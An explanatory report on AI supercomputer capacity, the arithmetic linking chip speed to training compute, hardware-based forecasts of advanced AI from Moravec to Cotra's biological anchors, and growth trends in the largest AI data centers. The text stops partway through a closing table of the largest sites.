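# Supercomputer capacity, the feasibility of large-scale AI training, and safety oversight

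## How computer speed becomes a trained model

Training turns a blank AI model into a useful one. A computer feeds the model examples and adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. The largest models need so much arithmetic that developers spread the work over tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and run them for weeks or months. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the amount of arithmetic used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. The models' abilities have grown along with it.

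The machines used to train large AI models cost billions of dollars and can draw as much power as a medium-sized city, which makes them hard to hide. Some people who want governments to oversee AI have therefore proposed overseeing these machines first. The term "supercomputer" now covers both scientific supercomputers and AI data centers. Laboratories and universities run the scientific machines, which the public TOP500 list ranks by speed on a single benchmark. Companies run the AI data centers, which mostly don't appear on that list and are growing much faster.

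### Counting arithmetic

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of work, as kilometers measure distance, while FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures speed. Chipmakers often write "teraFLOPS" for a trillion (10^12) FLOP/s and "petaFLOPS" for a thousand times that, so the final S in a data sheet usually means "per second" rather than a plural. An exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP/s.

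A computer's speed means little without its precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits, and a common 16-bit format carries about three. Pilz and colleagues compare the difference to writing a sum of money as $15,228,349,053.84 or as $15 billion. Simulations of fluids or molecules mostly need the higher precision, because each step builds on the last and small errors can pile up. AI training consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) explains that this work tolerates lower precision without much loss of accuracy. Developers trained mostly with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, then moved to 16 bits. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, states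 in its *Methodology* for estimating data center capacity that, to the best of its knowledge, most of the largest training runs now use 8 bits.

Computers process short numbers faster because they take up less memory, so more of them reach the arithmetic circuits each second, and because they need smaller circuits. The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles, so many 16-bit multipliers fit in the space of one 64-bit multiplier. Since 2017, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has also built "Tensor Cores" into its chips, which multiply whole blocks of a matrix at once and run fastest at low precision.

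Nvidia's H100, a chip that developers have used widely since 2023, shows the effect. Nvidia lists peak speeds of 67 trillion FLOP/s at 64 bits, 1,979 trillion at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. The last two figures assume "sparsity", a technique that skips zeros and that most training does not use. Without it, the realistic peaks are about 989 trillion at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, so the chip is about 15 times faster at 16 bits than at 64.

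The gap has widened since then, as the peak speeds of five Nvidia chips show.

| Chip | 64-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 16-bit speed as a multiple of 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 7.8 | 125 | 16 |
| A100 | 19.5 | 312 | 16 |
| H100 | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| B200 | 37–40 | 2,250 | about 60 |
| B300 | 1.2 | 2,500 | about 2,000 |

The drop in the last row is deliberate. *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (2026), an audit of Nvidia's documentation, finds that 64-bit speed fell thirtyfold from the B200 to the B300. Software can recover some of that speed by combining many low-precision multiplications into one high-precision multiplication. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) estimates that a B300 could reach at most about 135 trillion FLOP/s this way, since each 64-bit operation takes about 37 operations at 8 bits. The drop doesn't matter for AI training, but it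 matters a good deal to anyone who judges a machine by its 64-bit speed.

### How much arithmetic a model takes

A language model is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in the chain. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the computer runs text through the model, which produces a probability for every possible next token. The computer compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then works backward through the chain to find how a small change in each parameter would have improved the prediction. It adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction and repeats the process over trillions of tokens.

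The total follows from counting. On the way forward, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The way back costs twice as much, because the computer must work out how the error depends on each parameter and also how it depends on each intermediate result. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

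Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) of text would take 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, FLOP.

The rule is an approximation, and two adjustments are common. If the developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those count. The rule also overestimates the computation for small models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, counts layer by layer the operations of the original transformer, the 2017 ancestor of today's language models, and arrives at 7.0×10^18 FLOP. The short rule gives 9.6×10^18. Most of the difference comes from the model's vocabulary tables, where the computer looks numbers up instead of multiplying. These tables hold a small share of a large model's parameters.

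### From machine to model

A machine never delivers its peak speed for a whole run. Chips wait for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips, and the share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilization. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30–50%. A machine with peak speed P and utilization U therefore does P × U useful FLOP each second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Dividing the work by the daily output gives the length of the run:

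**days of training = training compute / (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 86,400)**

Pilz and colleagues identify Colossus, a data center that Elon Musk's company xAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee, as the leading AI machine of March 2025, with 200,000 chips of the H100 family. Each chip can do 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, for a total of about 2×10^20 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, Colossus does 2×10^20 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 6.9×10^24 useful FLOP a day. The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at 5×10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would take Colossus about 72 days, and the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would take 21 hours.

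Changing one input at a time shows how far each can move the answer.

| Change to the Colossus example | Days for 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| Utilization of 30% | 96 |
| Utilization of 50% | 58 |
| Twice as many chips | 36 |
| 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, same utilization | 36 |
| A tenth as many chips | 723 |

A machine's speed is a rate, so a longer run completes more computation. If xAI kept Colossus on one model for nine months, the machine would complete about 1.9×10^27 FLOP, nearly four times as much as in the 72-day example run. A rival with only 53,000 of the same chips could match the 72-day run by training for nine months. Within limits, a developer can therefore make up for a slower machine by training for longer.

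Outsiders use the same formula in reverse to estimate training compute that a developer has not disclosed. OpenAI reported that training its 2020 image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. Epoch AI multiplies this by the chip's 125 trillion FLOP/s, an assumed utilization of 30% and the 86,400 seconds in a day, and gets 8.1×10^21 FLOP. At its theoretical peak speed, Colossus could do that much computation in under two minutes.

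Because chips differ, comparing whole machines requires a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one H100 at its peak speed. Epoch AI adds up the peak 8-bit speed of all the chips at a site, without sparsity, and divides by the H100's 1.979×10^15 operations per second. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The largest data center in Epoch AI's key figures, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents. If its chips run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, as the H100 does, it could complete the example run in three weeks.

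### What speed leaves out

In practice, nobody could train iGPT-L in two minutes. A model that small cannot be divided into 200,000 useful portions, and the chips would spend nearly all their time exchanging results. Peak speed is an upper bound, and several other factors determine how close a developer comes to it and whether the run happens at all.

Training a large model takes more memory than one chip has. At 16 bits, 100 billion parameters fill 200 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. Training also stores corrections and running averages for every parameter, and a common recipe takes about 16 bytes per parameter in all. The total is 1.6 terabytes, the full memory of 20 H100s, before any text goes in. Memory speed matters as much as memory size. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second, so to stay busy at 16 bits it must do about 300 operations on every byte it reads. According to figures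 from Dongarra and colleagues, 16-bit speed grew 18-fold from the V100 to the B200 while memory speed grew about 9-fold, so keeping the arithmetic units busy has become harder.

Memory speed also explains why the H100-equivalent is a better unit for training than for inference, which means running finished models. Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed, but Pilz and colleagues note that it performs comparably on some inference work because its memory is fast.

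Because no large model fits on one chip, the chips must constantly pass results to each other. The direct link between neighboring H100s carries 900 gigabytes a second, about a quarter of the rate at which each chip reads its own memory, and connections across a building are slower still. A site with a poor network can therefore have a high peak speed but low utilization. A better network is a fairly cheap fix, costing roughly 10–20% of the price of the whole machine, according to Pilz and colleagues. Software problems can be harder to fix. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AMD's MI300X was less useful for large-scale training than the H100, despite its higher theoretical speed.

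The more chips a training run uses, the more often one fails. Even if each chip fails on average only once in ten years, 200,000 chips will have about 55 failures a day. Each failure can stall the run if every chip has to wait for the others. Developers therefore save copies of the model at intervals and, after a failure, restart from the latest copy with spare chips. The waiting and the repeated work lengthen the run.

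Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus needed $7 billion of hardware and 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 US households use, though they warn that their cost figures could be off by a factor of three. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a complete site costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networks and the rest to buildings, land and power connections. A single training run costs far less than the machine. If the hardware of Colossus lasts four years, a 72-day run uses about a twentieth of its life, or some $350 million, before electricity and salaries. Developers can also rent machines instead of buying them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies.

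On current estimates, data is not yet the tightest limit on training, though it could in principle run out before computer speed becomes the limit. A model with a trillion active parameters would have to read about 83 trillion tokens to use up 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text. It projects that by 2030 developers will have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, counting images, video and repeated use. Even the low end would support a run of 6×10^28 FLOP, more than a hundred times the example. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how much of the material is good enough to train on.

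### Three meanings of "feasible"

People often mean different things by a "feasible" training run. Consider a run of 10^28 FLOP, twenty times the size of the example.

The training run is physically possible on Colossus if the model fits in memory and the data exists. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, it would take about four years.

Whether a developer can afford the run depends on the deadline. Finishing in nine months would require more than five times the speed of Colossus, or over a million H100s. Scaled up in proportion from Colossus, the hardware would be worth about $37 billion and need 1.6 gigawatts of power. A handful of companies and governments can pay for that. Newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic would lower the price, so a run can become affordable on the same budget.

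A feasible run may still not be worth doing, because the developer could wait or spend the money on something else. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor choice at the current pace of progress, and a short calculation gives a similar figure. If better methods triple what a developer gets out of each FLOP every year, and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much arithmetic each year, money spent on training becomes about 4.05 times as productive each year. For a fixed completion date, starting earlier adds training time but commits the developer to older chips and methods. The result of a run of L years is then proportional to L × 4.05^(−L), which is greatest when L = 1/ln(4.05), or 0.715 years. That is 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate, whose uncertainty range is about 6 to 14 months. The four-year run on Colossus is so much longer than this that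 a developer who waited three years and then started on new hardware would overtake it.

The length of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If runs keep lengthening at that rate, they will reach this ceiling around 2027. After that, developers who want more training compute will need faster machines, higher utilization, or several sites working together.

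The two questions to settle are whether machine speed governs what developers can train, and whether tracking the speed of the largest machines gives useful warning of what is coming.

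## The view that computer speed sets the date of advanced AI

The oldest argument for this view is that a computer as fast as the human brain should be able to think as well as a person, so extending the trend in computer speed gives the date. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave this argument its best-known form in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). In *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book from the same year, he wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power".

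### Moravec's estimate

Moravec counted in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers understood its job and had written programs that did something similar. About a million nerve fibers leave the human retina. Each reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection, which gives:

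**100 instructions × 1 million detections × 10 images per second = 1,000 MIPS**

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put its work at 100 million MIPS.

Scaling up by size is the riskier step because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing for its volume as the retina, and that programmers can imitate it just as efficiently. Moravec granted that his figure leaves only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, probably too few to simulate one. He envisioned efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

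Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because Moravec had no separate evidence for that fraction.

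In 1998 the fastest supercomputers ran at a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of the target, and Moravec expected their successors to pass it within a decade. He did not expect AI to arrive with them, arguing that nobody would "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human" while people were plentiful and physicists needed the machine. Humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

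That date depends heavily on the growth rate. By Moravec's account, AI programs ran on about 500 MIPS in 1998, so they needed between 17 and 18 more doublings. Doubling every year, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, would have taken until around 2016, while doubling every two years, the pace of earlier decades, would take until around 2033.

Moravec also used hardware to explain why AI had disappointed. General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but AI researchers' budgets shrank about as fast as computers got cheaper. Researchers went from $10 million supercomputers in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, and their programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognize speech and steer cars across the country. Chess was the exception during the stall. Computer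 companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily for forty years. This contrast is good evidence that a lack of hardware held AI back, but weaker evidence that hardware was enough, since Moravec credited the chess programs' rise to "a handful of good ideas" as well as to speed.

### Copying the brain in detail

Moravec wanted to match what the brain does. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, estimated the computing power needed for whole brain emulation, which would also copy how the brain works. Their estimate depends on how much detail the copy needs. A network of simplified neurons that send each other pulses, or spikes, would take 10^18 FLOP/s. A model of the electrical behavior along each neuron's branches would divide the brain into about 10^15 compartments and update each one 10,000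 times a second, at 1,000 FLOP per update, which comes to 10^22 FLOP/s. Adding the chemistry inside the cells raises the figure to 10^25 FLOP/s.

Sandberg and Bostrom used the trend in supercomputers to project enough speed for these three levels in 2019, 2033 and 2044. The slower trend in ordinary computers gave 2042, 2068 and 2087. They labeled all six as dates for a $1 million budget, but the supercomputer projection starts from Roadrunner, a Los Alamos machine that reached 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million. The supercomputer dates are therefore better read as dates for the world's leading machines.

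Grace (2015), a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, expressed these estimates in FLOP/s. She converted Moravec's 100 million MIPS to about 3×10^13 and added a figure of 10^16 from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The last column of the table below divides each estimate by the H100's 16-bit peak speed.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
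| Retina, scaled up (Moravec) | 3×10^13 | $3 | 0.03 |
| Imitating the brain's functions (Kurzweil) | 10^16 | $1,000 | 10 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | $100,000 | 1,000 |
| Electrical detail | 10^22 | $1 billion | 10 million |
| Electrical detail and cell chemistry | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 10 billion |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 10^11. Even if computing power per dollar grew tenfold every four years, as Grace assumed, the first and last rows would be more than 45 years apart.

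### From running a mind to training one

All of these figures describe the speed needed to run a mind that already exists. They leave out what it takes to produce one, which for current AI means training. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford it. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

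Cotra started from a brain that does about 10^15 FLOP/s. She allowed ten times as much for a model, because engineers' designs still seemed cruder than the brain's, and from the usual proportions of neural networks she estimated that it would have about 3×10^14 parameters. The training compute then follows from a formula:

**training compute = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the FLOP the model does per subjective second, which is one second of experience at human speed. H is the horizon length, the amount of experience the model needs before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model that answers customer service calls gets feedback within minutes, but feedback on other skills might take years. The rest of the formula is the number of these stretches of experience that training requires, which grows with the number of parameters, P, at a rate Cotra took from experiments on smaller models.

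Her median estimates ranged from about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons to 10^38 for long ones. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the low estimate equals 10^15 seconds, or about 30 million years, of experience. Ten H100s could run the finished model at human speed, but training it with 2020 methods would take Colossus about 4,000 years.

Cotra gave the most weight to these neural network estimates, but she had others. One assumed that training would take as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, and another as much as all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. A third based the model's number of parameters on the size of the human genome. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she assigned a 10% probability to all the estimates being far too low. She then projected the price of computing, how much developers would be willing to spend, and how much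 better algorithms would reduce the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Strictly speaking, those are the odds that somebody could afford the computation. Cotra warned that the model would probably overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because data or testing could hold developers back even when they had the hardware. In the long term it would underestimate the chance, because researchers would probably find another way to build it.

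### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the late 1990s, rejected all such estimates in 2021. In his view, the date of advanced AI depends on three things: how much hardware is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much hardware a mind needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. The brain is the only data point on the other two, and it was produced by evolution, a process nothing like engineering. Yudkowsky compared these estimates to a forecast based on electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and AI systems use energy too differently for that comparison to be informative, and he argued that the same is true of computation.

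Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's model does not depend on AI resembling the brain or evolution. The model estimates the cost of one expensive route to transformative AI. If that route would work, then by the time somebody can afford it, somebody will probably have built transformative AI by that route or a cheaper one. Karnofsky called this "bounding, not pinpointing", meaning that the model gives a soft latest date, which better methods can only make earlier.

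So Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about whether the compute-heavy route would work at all. Yudkowsky suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to GPT-3's design, with decades of refinement, had a good chance. Events since then favor Karnofsky, although nobody has run the exact test, because developers changed their training methods as they scaled up.

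Yudkowsky also said that forecasters tend to place advanced AI about thirty years away, whatever the year, and that Cotra's median fit this pattern. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't fit it very closely. He also thought Moravec's early forecasts had held up well compared with the usual alternative, which was to assume that advanced AI was nowhere near.

A later critique, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), challenges the model's arithmetic. A chain of rough guesses can give a usable answer when each guess is off by a factor of two or so, because some of the errors cancel. The critique argues that this fails when one link has no connection to reality, as in the evolution anchor, where nematode worms account for more than 90% of the computation. Alexander had defended the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) by arguing that the extreme anchors offset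 each other, so keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the date. That defense supports the model's date more than its method, since nothing guaranteed that the extremes would balance.

### What happened when the hardware arrived

Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed on schedule. In 2008, ten years after his paper, Roadrunner ran about 30 times faster than that estimate. AI researchers at the time could hardly have used this speed, because neural networks more than a few layers deep did not train properly and there was no standard way to turn much more computation into much better results. In 2007, the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because a single larger one would not have done better.

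By 2015 computing was cheap enough to test Moravec's economic argument too. Grace calculated that a machine able to do a $50-an-hour job around the clock for three years would be worth about $1 million, a thousand times Moravec's threshold. By his estimate of the brain's computing power, such a machine was already cheap. If he was right about the brain and hardware mattered far more than software, she wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution". There was no such revolution, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong. Moravec had already pushed his date back in 2009, when he wrote that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years because computers were no longer getting cheaper as quickly. Grace could not find that slowdown in the price data.

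Moravec's original date for cheap hardware was more accurate than his revised one. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the hardware of Colossus cost $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. At 16 bits, each chip matches about 33 human brains by Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. That is roughly $1,000 per brain, in the decade he originally named. AI with broad abilities appeared in the same decade. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the best public models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

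The match in dates is striking, but developers trained the models in data centers millions of times as fast as Moravec's estimate for the human brain, not on $1,000 machines. They then ran copies on far less hardware. Moravec had foreseen this arrangement, writing that big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the learning and pass the results on to large numbers of robots. But he did not apply the idea to his forecast. If one training run can supply any number of copies, an expensive machine no longer produces just "one ersatz-human", and his reason for expecting its owners to refuse to use it this way no longer applies.

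Supercomputers have also passed Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest figure, 10^18 FLOP/s. The leader of the TOP500 first exceeded it in 2022, three years after their date, and Colossus runs at about 200 times that speed at 16-bit precision. Still, nobody has emulated a human brain, because there is no map of what to simulate. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the traced connections. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest unless advanced AI speeds up the work, and estimates that each emulation would need 10,000–40,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus could therefore run at least five emulations today if the brain maps existed. Researchers call this situation,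 in which the hardware is available first, a hardware overhang.

Cotra's headline date has not come yet, but one of her anchors, the computation a brain does in a lifetime, has already failed. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP/s for about 30 years completes 10^24 FLOP. Training GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP, and the model did not transform the economy, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of the time.

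Alexander checked the rest of her model input by input against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, building on a review by John Crox. Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computing, which is impressive for a forecast made before the boom in data centers. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency. She expected it to improve by about 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%. Her main source was one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. That implies an improvement of about 68% a year, but she lowered the rate because she expected progress on general abilities to be slower. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

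The errors compounded. Cotra's model and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson projected that effective compute, the combined effect of hardware and better methods, would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, the projected rate gives a 600-fold increase and the actual rate a 140,000-fold increase. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its median date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

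Other forecasters did no better. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, ran Cotra's model on predictions from a 2022 tournament. The inputs from "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, produced only a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Epoch AI's data had already contradicted some of those inputs by 2023. Cotra had moved her own median estimate from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022.

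Both sides say this record supports them. Alexander argues that progress stayed smooth and measurable, as Cotra had expected, and that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky predicted has replaced deep learning. But he grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than 2050. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* counts reasoning at length before answering as such an approach, because it let GPT-5 improve on GPT-4 with only two to three times the training compute, whereas earlier generations had required increases of about a hundredfold. One commenter on the essay objects that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, and that its gains are much smaller than those from larger training runs.

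Whichever side is right about that, the hardware part of Cotra's forecast held up best. Alexander estimates that correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would have brought the forecast date very close to current expectations. With nearly the same hardware and spending, the projected date moves by about two decades depending on how fast algorithms improve.

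## The view that larger AI machines make larger and better models possible

Whereas Moravec and Cotra started from the brain, researchers who hold the modern version of the argument measure how fast machines and training runs have grown. They claim only that a larger machine lets a developer use more computation to train a model, and that models trained with more computation have mostly turned out better. This claim doesn't give a date for advanced AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of headline estimates from November 2026, describes AI progress as "dominated by scale" and estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

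### Scaling laws

The evidence that more computation makes better models comes largely from scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs of different sizes. It relates training compute to prediction error, which measures how badly a model guesses the next token in text it has not seen. A common form is:

**prediction error = floor + A / C^α**

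C is the training compute, and A and α are fitted constants. The floor is the error that remains however much compute is used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If α is 0.15, a plausible value for language models, and the developer enlarges the model and its training data together, each hundredfold increase in compute halves the error above the floor. The curve is smooth enough that a developer can train several small models, fit a line to their results, and forecast the error of a model that costs a thousand times as much before paying to train it.

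Forecasting what the model will be able to do is much harder. Prediction error is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy, while a particular skill may depend on a few hard ones. On tasks with many steps, a small improvement in accuracy per step can also greatly increase the success rate. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time, and raising its accuracy per step to 99% increases that to about 60%. Even a developer who could predict the drop in error exactly wouldn't know which tasks the model would suddenly be able to complete.

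Benchmark scores rise with training compute, but the relationship is loose. For each of several benchmarks, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating scores to training compute, then used the curves to estimate the training compute of models whose developers had disclosed too little about them. On models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

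The law also holds only for a given training method. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method. Methods also affect how fast models improve. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI fits a single growth rate to training compute since 2020, so compute alone probably doesn't explain the faster pace.

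### How fast the machines grew

Pilz and colleagues published the most detailed history of the machines in 2025. Their dataset covers about 500 "AI supercomputers" that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. To qualify, a system had to use AI chips, be on a single campus and be at least 1% as fast as the leading system at the time. The researchers ran web searches for successive 12-day windows, used a language model to extract names and chip counts from the results, and checked each candidate by hand. They also used company announcements and TOP500 entries with many AI chips.

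They estimate that they found only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The dataset covers the largest machines better, including about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. Coverage also varied by company, with about half of Meta's capacity included and none of Apple's. To measure growth, they fitted trend lines to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating. The last column below gives those trends, and the others compare Summit, a US government machine for science that led at the start of 2019, with Colossus.

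| | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Ratio | Trend, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits (FLOP/s) | 3.5×10^18 | 2×10^20 | 57 | 2.5× |
| Number of chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7 | 1.6× |
| Speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 125 | 989 | 8 | 1.6× |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $200 million | $7 billion | 35 | 1.9× |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 23 | 2.0× |

More chips and faster chips contributed about equally to the growth in speed. Cost and power use rose more slowly than speed because newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt. Energy efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year, and nearly all of that gain came from the chips, since cooling systems and other building equipment already wasted little power.

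Growth was less steady than the trend line suggests. A 57-fold increase in a little over six years is only about 1.9-fold a year, well below the 2.5-fold trend, because Summit was unusually large for its time. Meta's machine, the leader in June 2024, was only seven times as fast as Summit had been five years earlier, but nine months later Colossus was eight times as fast as Meta's machine. The 2.5-fold rate therefore describes the leading machines as a group better than the single largest one.

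### From faster machines to larger training runs

Faster machines explain most of the growth in training compute, and longer runs explain much of the rest. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Multiplying the yearly trends gives:

**1.6 (more chips) × 1.6 (faster chips) × 1.4 (longer runs) ≈ 3.6**

The missing factor of about 1.2 has two sources. Company machines, which carry out nearly all large training runs, grew faster than the leading group as a whole, and some of them gained speed by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. The performance of the leading company machines, measured at their fastest precision, grew 3.0-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.4-fold yearly growth in run length gives the full 4.2. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips and the speed of each chip each account for about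 a third of the growth, and longer runs account for a little under a quarter.

The largest AI training runs and the leading company machines grew at similar rates, but the runs needed far less speed than the machines had. Pilz and colleagues estimated the machine speed that each of the largest known runs needed, assuming 40% utilization. Between 2019 and 2025, the leading company machines consistently had about ten times that speed. The speed needed grew 3.4-fold a year, while the machines' speed grew 3.0-fold, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

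Several factors probably explain this tenfold margin. A company may split a site among many users and jobs. Developers also spend much of their capacity on experiments, which the comparison leaves out. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted by Transformer, said that developers need to be sure they have the right method before they commit to a long and costly run. Some large runs may also have remained secret.

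Grok 4 probably came closer to the limit. By the same measure, at 8 bits, a training run of its size would have needed half of Colossus for 72 days or about an eighth of it for nine months.

With a tenfold margin, a developer could have trained a much larger model on existing hardware but chose to use the capacity for other things. The matching growth rates therefore do not show that the largest machine sets a hard limit on model size. It would set one if every developer trained on the whole machine, and each new record would then lead directly to a larger model.

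### The record since 2024

The largest sites have kept growing since Pilz and colleagues collected their data. Epoch AI found that the record capacity of a single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Google held the record at the start of that period, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents at a site in Papillion, Nebraska. Colossus took the record in September 2024. Sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta then held it at different times until June 2026, when a second Colossus took it with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Extrapolating the trend that Pilz and colleagues measured gives about 500,000 for that month.

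The evidence for this apparent acceleration is weak. Epoch AI's figure rests on ten data points from five sites. When its researchers randomly varied the estimated sizes and dates within their margins of error, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, which includes the earlier trend. Epoch AI also measures speed at 8 bits, and Pilz and colleagues had found 3.0-fold growth for company machines by the most comparable measure.

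By late 2026, Epoch AI ranked the five largest known sites by capacity as follows. The power figures cover only the computing equipment, not cooling.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 |
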